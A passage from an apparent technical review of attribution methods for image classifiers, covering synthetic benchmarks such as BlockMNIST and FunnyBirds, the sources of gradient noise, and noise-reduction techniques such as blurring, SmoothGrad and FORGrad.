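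Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, each image has the feature in one of several possible blocks, and the remaining blocks never contain it. They show that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in all the possible blocks and zero in the rest. This gradient rules out the blocks that never contain the feature, but it doesn't identify which of the possible blocks contains it in a given image.

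The proof is about the plain gradient. In the two-number example, IxG multiplies the second gradient by zero, so it gives the correct answer, (1, 0). In BlockMNIST, the null block contains bright lines, so the product need not be zero there. Shah and colleagues found that IG, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked the null block too.

The occlusion result raises the possibility that some of the apparent leakage is real influence from the null block, even though that block carries no information about the class. If occlusion marks the null block, covering part of it must have changed the score. The check with the null block set to zero showed only that the predicted class stayed the same, and a logit can change substantially without changing the prediction. BlockMNIST controls which block a network needs for classification, but the network may also respond to the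 null block.

Shah and colleagues leave open why adversarial training helps, but the two-number example suggests one possibility. A small change at the empty position shifts the score $x_1 + x_2$ but is no use for classification, so a network trained to resist such changes does better if it ignores small values. For positive features, the score $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.4) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4)$ ignores small values, and its gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0). Whatever the mechanism, the same formula gave a misleading map for one network and a good one for another, so the attribution method alone does not always explain a poor map at the pixels.

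### Later benchmarks

The distinction between what is informative and what a network uses matters even more in a recent test with photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the images. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. In a second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and a third had no watermarks.

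The networks trained on the first version relied on the clue. They ranked a random dog image above a random cat image 92% of the time when the watermark was associated with dogs, and 79% of the time when it was equally common on both. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more for these networks than for the others. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's training explained at most 3%. All five methods, including IG and two versions of LRP, computed attributions at the pixels, and their maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

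This result is serious for anyone who uses such maps to look for shortcuts, but two features of the design weaken it. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their maps don't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it. Also, a network may have to process the watermark even if it is useless for classification, for instance to subtract it from the fur underneath, so some attribution there can be correct.

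Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, aim for pixel-level ground truth. Each image shows one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty) on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds come from the same distribution for every class, so they can't help with classification, and the shape's colour, size, angle and position are random. ResNet18, VGG11 and two newer networks reached about 99% accuracy. The correct map is the outline or area of the shape, and the score is the cosine similarity between that mask and the attribution map. Some shapes are very small, which puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. Domeniconi and colleagues apply the Grad-CAM family at the end of the first stage rather than the final layer.

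FunnyBirds, an older dataset of computer-drawn birds, takes its ground truth from the network's behaviour. The procedure, as described in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), is to intervene on parts such as the beak or a wing and record how the prediction changes. This avoids assuming that the network uses whatever is informative, but it identifies only the part that mattered, not the pixels within it.

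### Inside the correct cell

DiFull can show that a map is wrong outside the correct cell but, like GridPG, it can't show that a map is right inside that cell.

Even when maps are compared with a mask of the object, a faithful map can score lower than an unfaithful one. Suppose a network recognises triangles by their corners, and a faithful map marks only the corners, which make up a quarter of the triangle's pixels. Its cosine similarity with the full mask is 0.5, while a blob that covers the whole triangle and an equal area of background scores 0.71. Domeniconi and colleagues can be confident that the background is irrelevant, but their design doesn't show which parts of the shape the network relied on.

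*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only when paired with handcrafted models, because a trained network may not follow the rule that generated the data. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, had built such a model, a small convolutional network with every weight set by hand. It detects simple patterns, combines them with logical operations such as "and" and "or", and allows a ground truth for each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad both reached a precision of 0.7 on pixels that counted in favour of the class, but only 0.44 and 0.47 on pixels that counted against it. A grid score would not reveal that weakness, because it discards negative values.

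Even when the source of the evidence is known, the correct map is partly a matter of choice. For example, an "or" neuron and an "and" neuron both output 1 when their two inputs are 1, but either input alone would have been enough for the "or" neuron, while both were necessary for the "and" neuron.

| Credit for each input | "Or" neuron | "And" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth of Brandt and colleagues | 1/2 | 1 |
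| IG with a zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop in output when that input is removed | 0 | 1 |

The ground truth matches IG for the "or" neuron and removal for the "and" neuron. An IG map would therefore score lower on the "and" neuron, even though its two attributions sum exactly to the output and the ground-truth attributions sum to twice the output.

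## Where the noise in gradients comes from

Rao and colleagues attribute the poor localization of IxG and IG at early layers to noisy gradients. This noise comes from the function the network computes, not from measurement error. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so running it twice on the same photograph gives the same map. Researchers have traced the noise to depth, downsampling, ReLUs and differentiation itself, and they disagree about whether it contains information.

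### Variation across pixels and across images

"Gradient noise" can mean either that the gradient changes sharply between neighbouring pixels in one map, or that it changes sharply at a fixed pixel when the image changes very slightly.

Roughness across pixels and sensitivity to small changes in the image can each occur without the other. A linear classifier whose weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel has a gradient map that is as rough as possible, but the map is the same for every image. If a network's logit is instead a rapidly oscillating function of the image's average brightness, every pixel has the same gradient, so the map is uniform, but brightening the image slightly can flip the sign of the whole map.

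In convolutional networks, how much the gradient varies between neighbouring pixels is related to how much it varies between similar images. If shifting the image by one pixel leaves the logit unchanged, the gradient map shifts with the image. The gradient at a pixel's right-hand neighbour then equals the gradient the pixel would have if the image moved one pixel to the left. Where the image is smooth, the shifted copy is nearly identical to the original, so variation between neighbours is also variation between similar images. In real networks, a one-pixel shift leaves the logit only roughly unchanged. A ResNet shrinks its grid by a factor of 32, so even without border effects, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to leave the logit unchanged.

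### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how gradients vary between inputs to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. They began with a network small enough to plot. It maps one number to another and has 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

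In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of the output weights of all the units that are on. As the input grows, units switch on one by one, each adding a small random weight to the sum. The gradient therefore follows a random walk, and nearby inputs have similar gradients because their sums share most of their terms. With 24 layers, the gradient plotted against the input looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. The gradient of a 50-layer residual network, where skip connections add each layer's input to its output, was between these extremes.

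The gradient at a unit is a sum over all paths from that unit to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and nothing otherwise. Because the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients for two images are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each image activates half of the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both images in any pair. Half of the units active for one image are then active for the other, so a path through $L$ layers that is active for one image has a $1/2^L$ chance of being active for the other.

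A skip connection adds a route around the layer that is always open. The route through the layer is shared half of the time and the route around it is always shared, which averages to 3/4 per layer. Batch normalization slows the decay much further because it scales down the later layers' contributions. In the formula, $\beta$ multiplies each layer's output before it is added to the skip connection.

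| Network | Correlation after $L$ layers | $L = 5$ | $L = 20$ | $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.03 | 0.000001 | About $10^{-30}$ |
| Residual | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.24 | 0.003 | About $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual with batch normalization, $\beta = 1$ | About $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, their model predicts a correlation of 0.7 even after 100 layers.

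The proofs cover fully connected networks, so experiments tested convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on random batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. The pattern of correlations between images' gradients quickly disappeared with depth in the plain networks, but was still visible at 50 layers in the residual networks.

Two things limit what this explains about attribution maps. The networks were all untrained, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The rates also apply only to pairs of images whose active units overlap no more than they would by chance, and nearly identical images overlap far more. If two images share a fraction $q$ of their active units in each layer, the same counting gives a correlation of $q^L$ in a plain network with $L$ layers. For 16 layers, that is 0.85 when the images share 99% of their active units and 0.19 when they share 90%.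 Depth still magnifies small differences, but the size of the effect depends on how many ReLUs a small change flips, which the theorem doesn't specify.

### Downsampling

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, looked at variation between neighbouring pixels. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the image and form large blobs, while the highest-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. To summarize a method's maps, they:

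1. compute the amplitude of every wave in each map and average it over 1,000 images;
2. average over all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction, which leaves a curve of amplitude against frequency, called the Fourier signature;
3. fit a straight line to the curve and take its slope.

A steep negative slope means that a map has little fine detail. A slope near zero means that it has a lot.

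On an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, maps from gradient methods contained more high-frequency power than maps from occlusion or RISE, with Grad-CAM in between. This is partly because occlusion gives one score to a whole patch and so can't produce pixel-sized speckles. Tracing the gradient back through the network layer by layer was more informative than comparing the maps.

Max-pooling is a likely source of roughness because it passes the gradient of each block to one position only. Suppose a block of four activations feeds a pooled output whose gradient is 4:

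| Position | Activation | Gradient after max-pooling | Gradient after average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If every block has the same output gradient, average pooling gives a flat map, while max-pooling gives dots surrounded by zeros. Max-pooling can also make the gradient vary between nearly identical images. If the bottom left activation were 2.9, raising it by 0.2 would move the block's entire gradient from the top right position to the bottom left.

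A strided convolution, whose filter moves more than one position at a time, leaves a similar pattern. When a filter three positions wide moves two at a time, it covers every second position twice and the others once. The gradient then alternates between 2 and 1, even with equal weights everywhere.

In ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues found no strong high-frequency pattern in the block nearest the logit. A checkerboard appeared after the first downsampling step, and high-frequency power kept growing towards the input. The slope jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks and stayed roughly level within them. An untrained ResNet50 gave a very similar curve, so the pattern can appear without training. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, the slopes fell at every layer.

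Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes are comparable only within a block, because the array size changes between blocks. The jumps occur between blocks, so on their own they are weaker evidence than they look. Comparing max-pooling with average pooling at the same layer avoids this problem. But in the ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues replaced both max-pooling and strided convolutions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

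Their tests on VGG16 isolate the effect of pooling more clearly, because its convolutions have a stride of 1. During backpropagation, the convolutions within a block gradually smoothed the gradient, and each max-pooling step increased its high-frequency power again. With average pooling, the high-frequency power was lower after each pooling step than after the convolutions.

In VGG16, max-pooling with a stride of 1, which doesn't shrink the grid, added less high-frequency power per layer than max-pooling with a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. With a stride of 1, max-pooling still passes the gradient only to the largest activations, but its windows overlap. The high-frequency power therefore seems to come more from choosing a maximum and shrinking the grid together than from choosing a maximum alone.

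### Differentiation amplifies small ripples

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) identifies a cause of noise that would operate even without pooling. If one pixel's value varies while the rest of the image stays fixed, the network's output traces a curve, which can be written as a sum of waves. A high frequency means that the output changes quickly with the pixel's value, not across the width or height of the image, so the analysis concerns variation between nearly identical images.

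Differentiating $\sin(\omega x)$ gives $\omega \cos(\omega x)$, so each wave's amplitude grows in proportion to its frequency. For example, take

$$f(x) = 10 \sin(x) + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The second term is a ripple one-thousandth as high as the main wave, too small to see on a plot of $f$. But in the derivative, $10\cos(x) + 10\cos(1000x)$, the two waves are equally large.

Many attribution methods, including IG and SmoothGrad, average the gradient over altered copies of the image. With $\tilde{x}$ for an altered copy, $\hat{f}(\omega)$ for the strength of each wave in the network's output and $\hat{p}(\omega)$ for the Fourier transform of the distribution of alterations, the average is

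$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(\tilde{x})\right] = \int 2\pi i\, \omega\, \hat{f}(\omega)\, \hat{p}(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues show in two theorems that the factors multiplying $\hat{f}$ act as opposite kinds of filter. The gradient, which contributes the factor $\omega$, is a high-pass filter, meaning that for a given bound, its strength stays below the bound at all frequencies under some threshold. Averaging over any perturbation, which contributes $\hat{p}(\omega)$, is a low-pass filter, whose strength stays below the bound at all frequencies above some threshold.

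The theorems require that the network's output has a Fourier transform, and the suppression of high frequencies holds for perturbations spread over a continuous range, not for every perturbation. With no perturbation, $\hat{p}$ is constant and filters nothing, as the paper notes for the plain gradient. A perturbation that switches a pixel between only two values doesn't suppress all high frequencies, because its $\hat{p}$ is a cosine, which doesn't decay.

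Together, the two filters let through a band of frequencies in the middle. For squared gradients averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined filter is

$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

The map emphasizes the frequency $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$ most, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves that frequency. Different noise levels can therefore produce contradictory maps from the same network and photograph, as Mehrpanah and colleagues also prove.

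The high-pass theorem holds for every differentiable function, so it can't fully explain the noise in gradients. A linear network, for example, has no high-frequency variation for differentiation to amplify. In networks with noisy gradients, something else must create that variation, such as thousands of ReLUs switching on and off.

### Is the noise information?

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies in gradients are "non-informative" and can count as noise. Their evidence comes from the basic use of a gradient, which is to predict how the output changes when the input changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

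$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

They removed the high spatial frequencies from the gradient, repeated the prediction with what was left, and compared the error with that of the unfiltered gradient. The cut-offs ranged from 224, which removes nothing, to 5, which keeps only very large blobs. On a ResNet50, the error stayed very close to that of the unfiltered gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or uniform noise gave larger errors. On two newer networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, they also used a smooth blob at a random position as a control, and its error was at least twice that of the most heavily filtered gradient. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for a good prediction, and the low frequencies of the real gradient contain information.

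Whether a gradient's high frequencies help predict a change in the network's output depends on the step, meaning how the pixels are changed. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5 and −3. Filtering out the difference between them leaves 1 and 1. If both pixels get brighter by 0.1, the full gradient and the filtered one both predict a change of 0.2. If the first gets brighter by 0.1 and the second gets darker by 0.1, the full gradient predicts 0.8 and the filtered one predicts 0. A smooth step therefore can't be used to measure what the high frequencies contribute. A complementary test would keep only the high frequencies and check whether they predict the change better than the controls do.

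In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a rough gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, so a method that smooths the gradient map explains a different, smoother network.

The paper's main theorem is that for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the high-frequency end of the gradient's spatial spectrum falls off in proportion to the high-frequency end of the network's spectrum along pixel values. So if the output responds abruptly to small changes in pixel values, the gradient map will be rough from one pixel to the next.

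The proof replaces the network with a kernel, a function that measures how similar the photograph is to a training image. Suppose the similarity at one pixel is $e^{-|a-b|}$, where $a$ is the pixel's value in the photograph and $b$ its value in the training image. The derivative with respect to $a$ is close to +1 when $a$ is just below $b$ and close to −1 when $a$ is just above $b$. Along a row where the photograph goes from slightly darker than the training image to slightly brighter, the gradient jumps from about +1 to about −1 between two neighbouring pixels. The gradient of a smoother similarity function, such as $e^{-(a-b)^2}$, passes gradually through zero.

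This assumes that the kernel approximates the trained network well and depends only on differences between images. The analysis also treats the image as continuous, considers one training image and one photograph, and requires their values to cross somewhere. Mehrpanah and colleagues think the values are highly unlikely never to cross, and they advise caution about the kernel approximation, particularly on questions of depth.

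They tested the idea by replacing ReLU with a smooth version:

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x; \beta) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in residual networks. Increasing it sharpens the function's bend at zero, and in the limit the function becomes ReLU. They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and stopped training each network when it reached the validation accuracy set for its dataset. To measure roughness, they averaged the frequencies in the gradient map, weighting each by its power. The average rose with $\beta$ on every dataset. On Imagenette, it was 0.390 for ReLU and 0.202 for $\beta = 0.9$. These values are meaningful only relative to each other.

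The experiment shows convincingly that the activation function can cause roughness, but it is less clear that the ReLU networks needed the high frequencies to classify images. When Mehrpanah and colleagues let training continue without the accuracy limit, the smoother networks ended with lower validation accuracy, as one would expect if sharp responses were useful. But the researchers also note that ReLU networks have better-established starting weights and converge more easily, which could explain the gap.

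Their measure of faithfulness, the change in average frequency between the plain gradient and the map under test, also can't distinguish removing meaningless variation from removing real evidence. For the ReLU network on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, and either kind of removal would produce such a gap. IG gave 0.396, so averaging along its path did not smooth the map across the image.

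Both sides can be right, because they test different things. In the example with the ripple, the full gradient at $x = 0$ is 20, and without the ripple it is 10. Here is how well each predicts the change in $f$:

| Step | Actual change | Predicted by the full gradient | Predicted without the ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

For a tiny step, the ripple accounts for half of the change, and a gradient without it is wrong. For a larger step, the gradient without the ripple is almost exact and the full gradient is off by a factor of two. The ripple is a real property of the function but has almost no influence on changes of any practical size. (The filter here acts along pixel values, whereas Muzellec and colleagues filter across the image. The kernel theorem is what suggests that the two go together.)

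High frequencies in a gradient can therefore be faithful to the network and still be useless for finding the goldfish. Some of them appear even in an untrained ResNet50, which has learned nothing about goldfish. Training also matters, since Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training made large gradients a much better guide to informative pixels without any change of architecture. Neither side of the dispute measured whether the high frequencies help locate the evidence for a class.

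### Fewer steps between a late layer and the logit

The gradient at a layer has passed back through everything in the head, and through nothing before it. A later layer therefore has fewer downsampling steps to roughen its gradient. For the three layers in Rao and colleagues' main comparison, the numbers of steps that shrink the grid, leaving out the final global average pooling, are:

| Layer | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
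|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |
| Final | 1 | 0 |

The head that follows the final layer of ResNet152 contains no downsampling step or ReLU, so each channel's gradient is constant across positions and neither kind of noise can occur. On VGG19, one max-pooling step remains after the final layer, and the plain gradient shows a checkerboard pattern.

Shattering would also make later layers less noisy, but by different amounts in the two networks. VGG19 has 19 weight layers between the pixels and the logit, 10 after the middle layer and 3 after the final one. At the rate for plain networks, the correlation is about 0.000002 at the pixels, 0.001 at the middle layer and 0.13 at the final one. ResNet152 has 50 residual blocks, 39 of them after its middle layer, and with $\beta = 1$ the correlation barely changes, from 0.14 at the pixels to 0.16 at the middle layer. These figures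 apply to untrained networks and unrelated images, so only the comparison between them matters. If shattering were the main cause of the noise, moving from the pixels to the middle of a ResNet should hardly help, whereas it should clearly help if downsampling were the main cause.

The evidence favours downsampling over depth as the source of variation across pixels. In the ResNet50 that Muzellec and colleagues examined, the slope stayed constant through the many layers of a block, though it should have risen if depth gradually added noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that making their trained networks deeper had little effect on the high-frequency end of the gradient's spectrum. Skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies, and batch normalization increased them considerably. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the result for skip connections is hard to reconcile with the work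 on shattering. The findings may not conflict, because Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients of different images in untrained networks, and a gradient map can be rough across its pixels while changing very little from one image to the next.

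## What happens to localization when the noise is reduced

For example, the target cell of a 2×2 grid might contain positive attribution of +12 and negative attribution of −4, while each of the other three cells contains +10 and −10. The localization score counts only positive values, so it is 12/(12 + 30), or about 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. Summing the values within each cell first cancels the noise, leaving 8 in the target cell and 0 in the others, which raises the score to 1.

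Cancelling the noise doesn't always help this much. If the other cells contained +12 and −6 instead, the score would be 0.25 before summing and 8/(8 + 18), about 0.31, after it. The gain is large only when the totals outside the target cell are close to zero or negative. The formulas don't guarantee such totals, so whether they occur has to be tested on trained networks.

### Blurring the finished map

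An ordinary photograph has no cells to sum over, so Rao and colleagues blur the finished IG or IxG map, replacing each value with a Gaussian-weighted average of the values around it. The window is K positions wide, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of K/4. Their largest window at the input pixels, K = 257, has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, compared with a cell width of 224 pixels.

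A blur can serve the same purpose as a sum, but it doesn't require the locations of the cells. The table below shows the values from the first example as rows of four pixels. The blur gives a pixel a weight of one half and each of its two neighbours a quarter. The table does not account for effects at the ends of rows.

| | Before blurring | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Target cell | +6, −2, +6, −2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
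| Each other cell | +5, −5, +5, −5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Positive and negative values cancel only if the blur window is wider than the patches of a single sign. If the sign changed only every 20 pixels, this small blur would leave most values unchanged.

On VGG19, blurring the attribution maps clearly improved the GridPG scores of both IG and IxG at the input and at the middle layer, and larger blurring windows improved them more. With a window size of K = 257, IG at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Averaged over many grids, the blurred IxG maps had positive attribution in the target cell and negative attribution in the other three, which is the desired pattern. In one grid with a dog and a wolf, the original IxG map for the dog concentrated on both animals, but after blurring with K = 129, only the dog had positive attribution.

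Blurring also changed which grids scored well. Rao and colleagues repeated their rank correlations with final-layer Grad-CAM for the blurred pixel-level maps:

| K | Standard deviation (pixels) | IG, VGG19 | IG, ResNet152 | IxG, VGG19 | IxG, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
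| 33 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 64 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The shallower networks showed the same pattern. For IG, the correlation peaked at K = 129, reaching 0.80 on VGG11 and 0.63 on ResNet18. For IxG, it peaked at K = 65, reaching 0.49 on VGG11 and 0.18 on ResNet18.

The correlations in these columns rise slowly at first. A blur with a standard deviation of two pixels would remove a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, but it raised the correlation for IG on VGG19 only from 0.30 to 0.35. Most of the gain came at 4 to 16 pixels, so much of the variation that spoils localization must extend over several pixels or more. This is consistent with the noise coming from downsampling, because each square of a checkerboard that arises deep in the network covers a block of pixels.

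The high correlation on VGG19 also helps interpret low GridPG scores. Grad-CAM at the final layer and blurred IG at the input pixels use different formulas at opposite ends of the network, yet they tend to localize badly on the same grids. Rao and colleagues found that the two methods' maps look alike even on these grids. This makes it more likely that the network responded to something in the wrong cell.

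### Why a blurred pixel map resembles a final-layer map

Rao and colleagues use the receptive field to explain the improvement. The logit for a grid is an average of local scores, and each score depends mostly on the pixels near the centre of its receptive field, a region called the effective receptive field. In a ReLU network without biases, the IxG values for one local score add up to exactly that score.

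Summing the IxG map over a window much wider than the effective receptive field gives a value close to the total of the local scores in that part of the image. This is because nearly all the pixels that affect a local score inside the window are also inside it, and few pixels in the window affect scores elsewhere. A Gaussian blur computes a weighted version of this sum at every position, so it turns a noisy pixel map into an approximate map of local class scores, which a good final-layer map also provides.

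This explanation requires the network's effective receptive field to be small compared with the blur, and its biases, which IxG leaves out, to contribute little. Rao and colleagues offer it as a possible reason and did not measure the effective receptive fields, but the widths they chose for their example maps fit it well. For IxG on VGG19, they used K = 129 at the pixels, 17 at the middle layer and 9 at the final layer. One position covers 8 pixels at the middle layer and 16 at the final layer, so the standard deviations correspond to about 32, 34 and 36 pixels of the photograph. Almost the same amount of blur gave good localization at all three depths.

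### What the blur costs

Blurring spreads some attribution across the borders between cells. A map that is uniform inside the target cell and zero elsewhere would score about 0.9 after blurring at K = 129 and about 0.8 at K = 257. Rao and colleagues found only a slight loss on DiFull, where the unblurred maps were nearly perfect. The loss may have been smaller than for a uniform map because photographed objects tend to sit near the middle of the frame. On GridPG, negative attribution in the neighbouring cells can cancel what leaks into them, but in DiFull the disconnected cells contain only zeros, so all the leakage lowers the score.

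The loss of detail is more serious. At K = 129, a single bright pixel becomes a spot about 76 pixels wide at half its height, a third of the width of one photograph. The final layer of VGG19 has 14 positions across the same width. The blurred pixel map is therefore coarser than the Grad-CAM map it resembles, as Rao and colleagues also noticed when they compared the two. They point out in its favour that it explains the whole network. The gradient does pass through every layer, but blurring removes the fine detail that might have shown which edges or textures the early layers picked up. The blurred map's remaining advantage over a final-layer map is that it starts from the pixels that affected the score rather than from the activations above them.

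One objection to the benchmark result is that GridPG only measures whether a map picks the right quarter of the image, so a blur almost as wide as an object does little to lower the score. Summing over whole cells would score even higher, yet produce a map with only four values. The VGG19 results give this objection some support. The localization score of blurred IG kept rising up to the widest window, but its agreement with Grad-CAM on individual grids fell from 0.78 to 0.72 over the last step.

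The gain is not an artefact, despite this objection. If the cell totals were unrelated to the class, each cell would be equally likely to have the highest total, and the average score would stay at chance however strong the blur. The pixel maps must therefore have contained information about the class, but the score doesn't measure how much. A target cell with +100.1 and −100 next to three cells with +100 and −100.1 would also go from 0.25 to 1 after summing, even though the positive and negative values in each cell differ by only one part in a thousand.

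A grid with more and smaller cells would be a harder test, as would object outlines. Rao and colleagues include one ordinary photograph in which the positive attribution gathers inside the object's bounding box after heavy blurring. This is encouraging, but one photograph isn't enough to show how often it happens.

### Batch normalization

On the ResNets, blurring IxG with wider windows did not systematically improve its GridPG score, and on ResNet152 its correlation with Grad-CAM never rose above 0.18. Blurring did improve IG on the same networks.

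Rao and colleagues blame batch normalization, which ResNets use and the standard VGG19 doesn't, because it supposedly randomizes the signs of contributions. Suppose an activation is 1 at one position and 3 at another, with a mean of 2 and a weight of 2. Without centring, the contributions are 2 and 6. With centring, they are −2 and +2, and a constant of 4 makes up the difference. The sign, which depended only on the weight, now also depends on whether the activation is above or below its mean.

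To test the idea, they repeated the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalization layers. As on the ResNets, wider windows brought no systematic improvement for IxG. This is good evidence that batch normalization is enough to remove the benefit, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that random signs are the reason, because a network with batch normalization also learns different weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that batch normalization makes gradients rougher, which might by itself make the noise in a map harder to reduce.

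The hypothesis as stated also has a problem. In the usual VGG19 with batch normalization, and in standard ResNets, a ReLU comes between the normalization and the next convolution. That convolution still receives no negative inputs, so the signs of its contributions are no more random than before.

A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids this problem. Suppose a filter adds up contributions of 6, batch normalization subtracts a mean of 4, and the ReLU passes on 2. IxG credits the inputs with 6, because it ignores the subtraction. Such errors can occur in every layer, and their total can differ from one part of the image to another, since it depends on which ReLUs are on. In the next table, two cells contribute to the "goldfish" logit separately:

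| | Goldfish cell | Another cell |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution to the logit | 6 | 0 |
| Part that comes from biases | 8 | −3 |
| Part that IxG assigns to the pixels | −2 | 3 |

In this case, even a perfect sum over each cell gives the wrong cell. Blurring removes variation within a cell, but it can't restore evidence missing from the attribution map.

The results for IG support this version, because IG with a zero baseline differs from IxG only in how it treats biases. Blurring helped IG but not IxG on the ResNets, so biases, including the constants from batch normalization, must account for the difference. The same argument applies to VGG19, which has ordinary biases even without batch normalization. IG reached a correlation of 0.78 on that network, and IxG only 0.44. IG is the safer choice for blurring pixel-level maps, although its lower correlations on the ResNets suggest that it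 doesn't remove the whole problem.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

SmoothGrad reduces noise without blurring, by averaging maps over noisy copies of the image:

$$M^{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with one value per pixel. The map $M$ can be any gradient-based map. In the Focus comparison, where SmoothGrad scored close to chance, $M$ was the plain gradient.

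SmoothGrad averages the gradient at each pixel over noisy copies of the image, whereas a blur averages neighbouring pixels within one map. SmoothGrad therefore keeps the full resolution, but it removes only what differs between copies. A blur would flatten the alternating gradient of the linear classifier described earlier, but SmoothGrad would leave it unchanged because that gradient is the same for every copy.

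Rao and colleagues compared blurring with SmoothGrad on pixel-level attributions for VGG11 and ResNet18. They applied SmoothGrad to both IG and IxG with 15 noisy copies per image, and reported the best result from noise levels between 1% and 30%. The blur had a fixed width of K = 129. On VGG11, blurred maps localized much better than SmoothGrad maps for both methods. On ResNet18, this was true for IG but not for IxG, which blurring didn't improve. On DiFull, the blurred maps lost a little localization because attribution leaked across the borders.

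The comparison used a tuned noise level for SmoothGrad but averaged only 15 noisy copies. If the noise in each copy were independent, averaging 15 maps would reduce it to about a quarter. A Gaussian blur with K = 129 averages over the equivalent of about 13,000 pixels, which would reduce independent noise to less than a hundredth. Real gradient noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so the blur's true reduction is far smaller, but the extra averaging helps to explain why the blur does so much better on a benchmark that doesn't penalize lost detail. SmoothGrad could do better than the blur on a test that required detail.

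The methods also differ greatly in computing time. Muzellec and colleagues found that attributions for 100 images on a ResNet50 took 0.78 seconds with the plain gradient, 46.6 seconds with SmoothGrad and 42.7 seconds with IG. Applying SmoothGrad to IG means running IG once for each noisy copy, so 15 copies would take more than ten minutes, about as long as RISE took (626 seconds). A blur needs no further passes through the network.

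### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues remove the noise one step earlier, before the gradient enters the attribution formula. Their method, FORGrad, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score at the pixels.
2. Use the Fourier transform to split it into waves, set every wave above a cut-off frequency to zero, and transform the rest back.
3. Use this filtered gradient in place of the original one, for example by multiplying it by the pixel values to get an IxG map.

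The best cut-off depends on the network and the attribution method, and even ResNets of different depths needed different cut-offs for the same method. A cut-off is therefore chosen in advance for each combination by testing a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet validation images. The chosen value has the highest average faithfulness score, which is based on how the class probability changes as pixels are removed and restored. Once the cut-off is known, the filter adds little to the running time, raising it from 0.78 to 0.89 seconds for the plain gradient on 100 images.

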